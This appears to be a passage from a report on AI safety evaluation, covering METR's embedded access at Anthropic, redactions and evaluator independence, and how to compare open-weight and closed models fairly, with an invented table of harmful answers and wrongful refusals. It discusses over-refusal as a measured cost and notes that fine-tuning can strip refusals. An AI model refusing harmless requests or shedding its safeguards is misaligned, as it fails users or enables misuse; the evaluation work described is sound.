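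Access still varies a lot between evaluations. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5's abilities, it had API access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The summary covers the model's effect on AI research and does not assess its alignment.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio,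 which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

The most detailed report from this kind of access is about the speed of research rather than safeguards. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

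It is also doubtful how much credit the September promises deserve. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment began well before the promises and is separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the details would help other developers go faster. METR's list of its publications up to 5 November attributes no report to the promises. By then, the promises had led to access and contracts, but no clear public example of a better safeguard.

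Deep access let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A tester who could only prompt the models would have had little basis for this judgement, because it depends on how Anthropic uses them.

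The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate. Their concern is reasonable even if Accenture does excellent work, because the public can't see most of the evidence and has to rely on the evaluator's independence.

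### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers comparing open-weight and closed models should send both the same requests and use the same graders, who shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. They should also give the attackers the same budget, measured in money or working hours. An attacker can spend $1,000 on either prompts or fine-tuning, but a limit on the number of prompts would barely constrain someone who can change the weights.

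The size of the budget affects the result. AISI found that raising the limits on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability and even how fast the best models seemed to be improving. OpenAI's system card therefore reports some results for Astra at several budgets. With a budget of ten attempts, the model passes only if it resists all ten. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the budget before the test begins so that testers can't stop at a convenient point.

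Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability, so a closed model of equal ability will usually be older, and one released at the same time will usually be more capable. A fair test therefore compares the open-weight model with both. The comparison at equal ability helps show whether the developers' training differs, while the one matched by release date shows what someone choosing a model today would get.

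Comparing an open-weight and a closed model from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Petrova and Burden tested one such pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Mini. Testing the same weights in two settings is even better. If a developer publishes an open-weight model and also hosts it, any difference between the hosted and downloaded versions must come from the host's filters, instructions or software.

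The report should keep the results for each level of access separate. It also needs to count wrongful refusals, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score for safety. In this invented example, testers sent the same harmful and harmless requests to two models of similar ability:

| Model and setting (all numbers invented) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
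|---|---|---|
| Closed, bare | 4% | 2% |
| Closed, deployed | 0.5% | 6% |
| Open-weight, as shipped | 12% | 1% |
| Open-weight, hosted with filters | 6% | 3% |
| Open-weight, after tampering | 90% | 0% |

A test needs enough requests to measure the lowest rate it is meant to detect. If a system answers 0.5% of harmful requests, a test with 200 of them would produce one answer on average, and 37% of such tests would produce none. A test with 2,000 requests would produce about ten. Many studies don't report this uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

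### Which model is safer?

A researcher who wants to know which developer better trained its model to refuse should compare 4% with 12%. By this measure, the closed model does three times as well. Testers can make this comparison only if the closed model's developer gives them access to the bare model.

A school choosing a chat service should compare 0.5% with 6%, a twelvefold difference. Training accounts for a factor of three. Filters account for a factor of four, because the closed provider's filters miss one harmful answer in eight and the other host's miss half. If the open-weight model's host installed filters that also missed only one in eight, its rate would fall to 1.5%. The choice would then be much closer, and the school might prefer whichever service refuses fewer of its pupils' ordinary questions.

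Repeated attempts raise these success rates. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries the same harmful request 20 times would succeed at least once 10% of the time against the closed service and 71% of the time against the hosted open-weight model. Real attempts are rarely independent, so testers should measure the success rate for each number of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

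Someone willing to use a modified copy faces no such obstacles, so the relevant figure for the open-weight model is 90%. For a government worried about deliberate misuse, the closed model is far safer as long as its weights stay secret.

The table has no figure for the closed model after tampering, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone stole the weights. Using 4% for the missing figure would be a mistake, because fine-tuning can undo a closed model's refusals too. The developer could measure the effect of tampering itself or let a trusted tester do it.

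A security team analysing an attack on its own network may care most about the second column, which shows how often each model refuses harmless requests. It could reasonably choose the open-weight model as shipped, which refuses 1% of them, over a closed service that refuses 6%. The team does not intend to misuse the model, so the 90% figure matters little to its choice, although it matters a great deal to everyone else.

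A hospital that wants an honest model needs to know how often each model invents a symptom or ignores an instruction to stop, which none of these numbers measure. The same design works for those tests, with the wrongful refusal column replaced by a count of correct statements that the model withholds or needlessly qualifies. The hospital should test each system as it would run it, including any fine-tuning of its own.

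### What public scrutiny has achieved

Open weights let anyone check a developer's safety claims without asking permission. In October 2026, AISI published a test of data filtering in open-weight protein models and found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. If the models had been closed, their developer could have refused the test or redacted the finding about fine-tuning.

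Public weights also allow research that a closed product rules out. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how confident a model is in its answer. Most methods of estimating that confidence use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which a fully closed product doesn't provide. The discovery that one direction largely controls refusal also depended on open weights, as did most research on why fine-tuning damages safeguards.

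It is harder to show that this scrutiny has improved safeguards. The clearest case is TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, whose developers fixed errors and narrowed their claims after outside researchers tested the released models. Their account of the safeguard became more accurate, but the revised method still failed under stronger attacks.

Attackers can also learn from open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models.

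Invited testing of closed products has led more directly to fixes. In 2025, the US government's CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits this kind of work with "real-world security improvements", though the company has an interest in promoting the partnership.

No study has yet compared how much public and invited scrutiny improve safeguards. Public scrutiny has clearly produced better knowledge of why safeguards fail, and closed developers benefit from it too. Open-weight developers seem to have been slow to apply it, since few of the model families in Paskov and colleagues' survey met their testing requirements.
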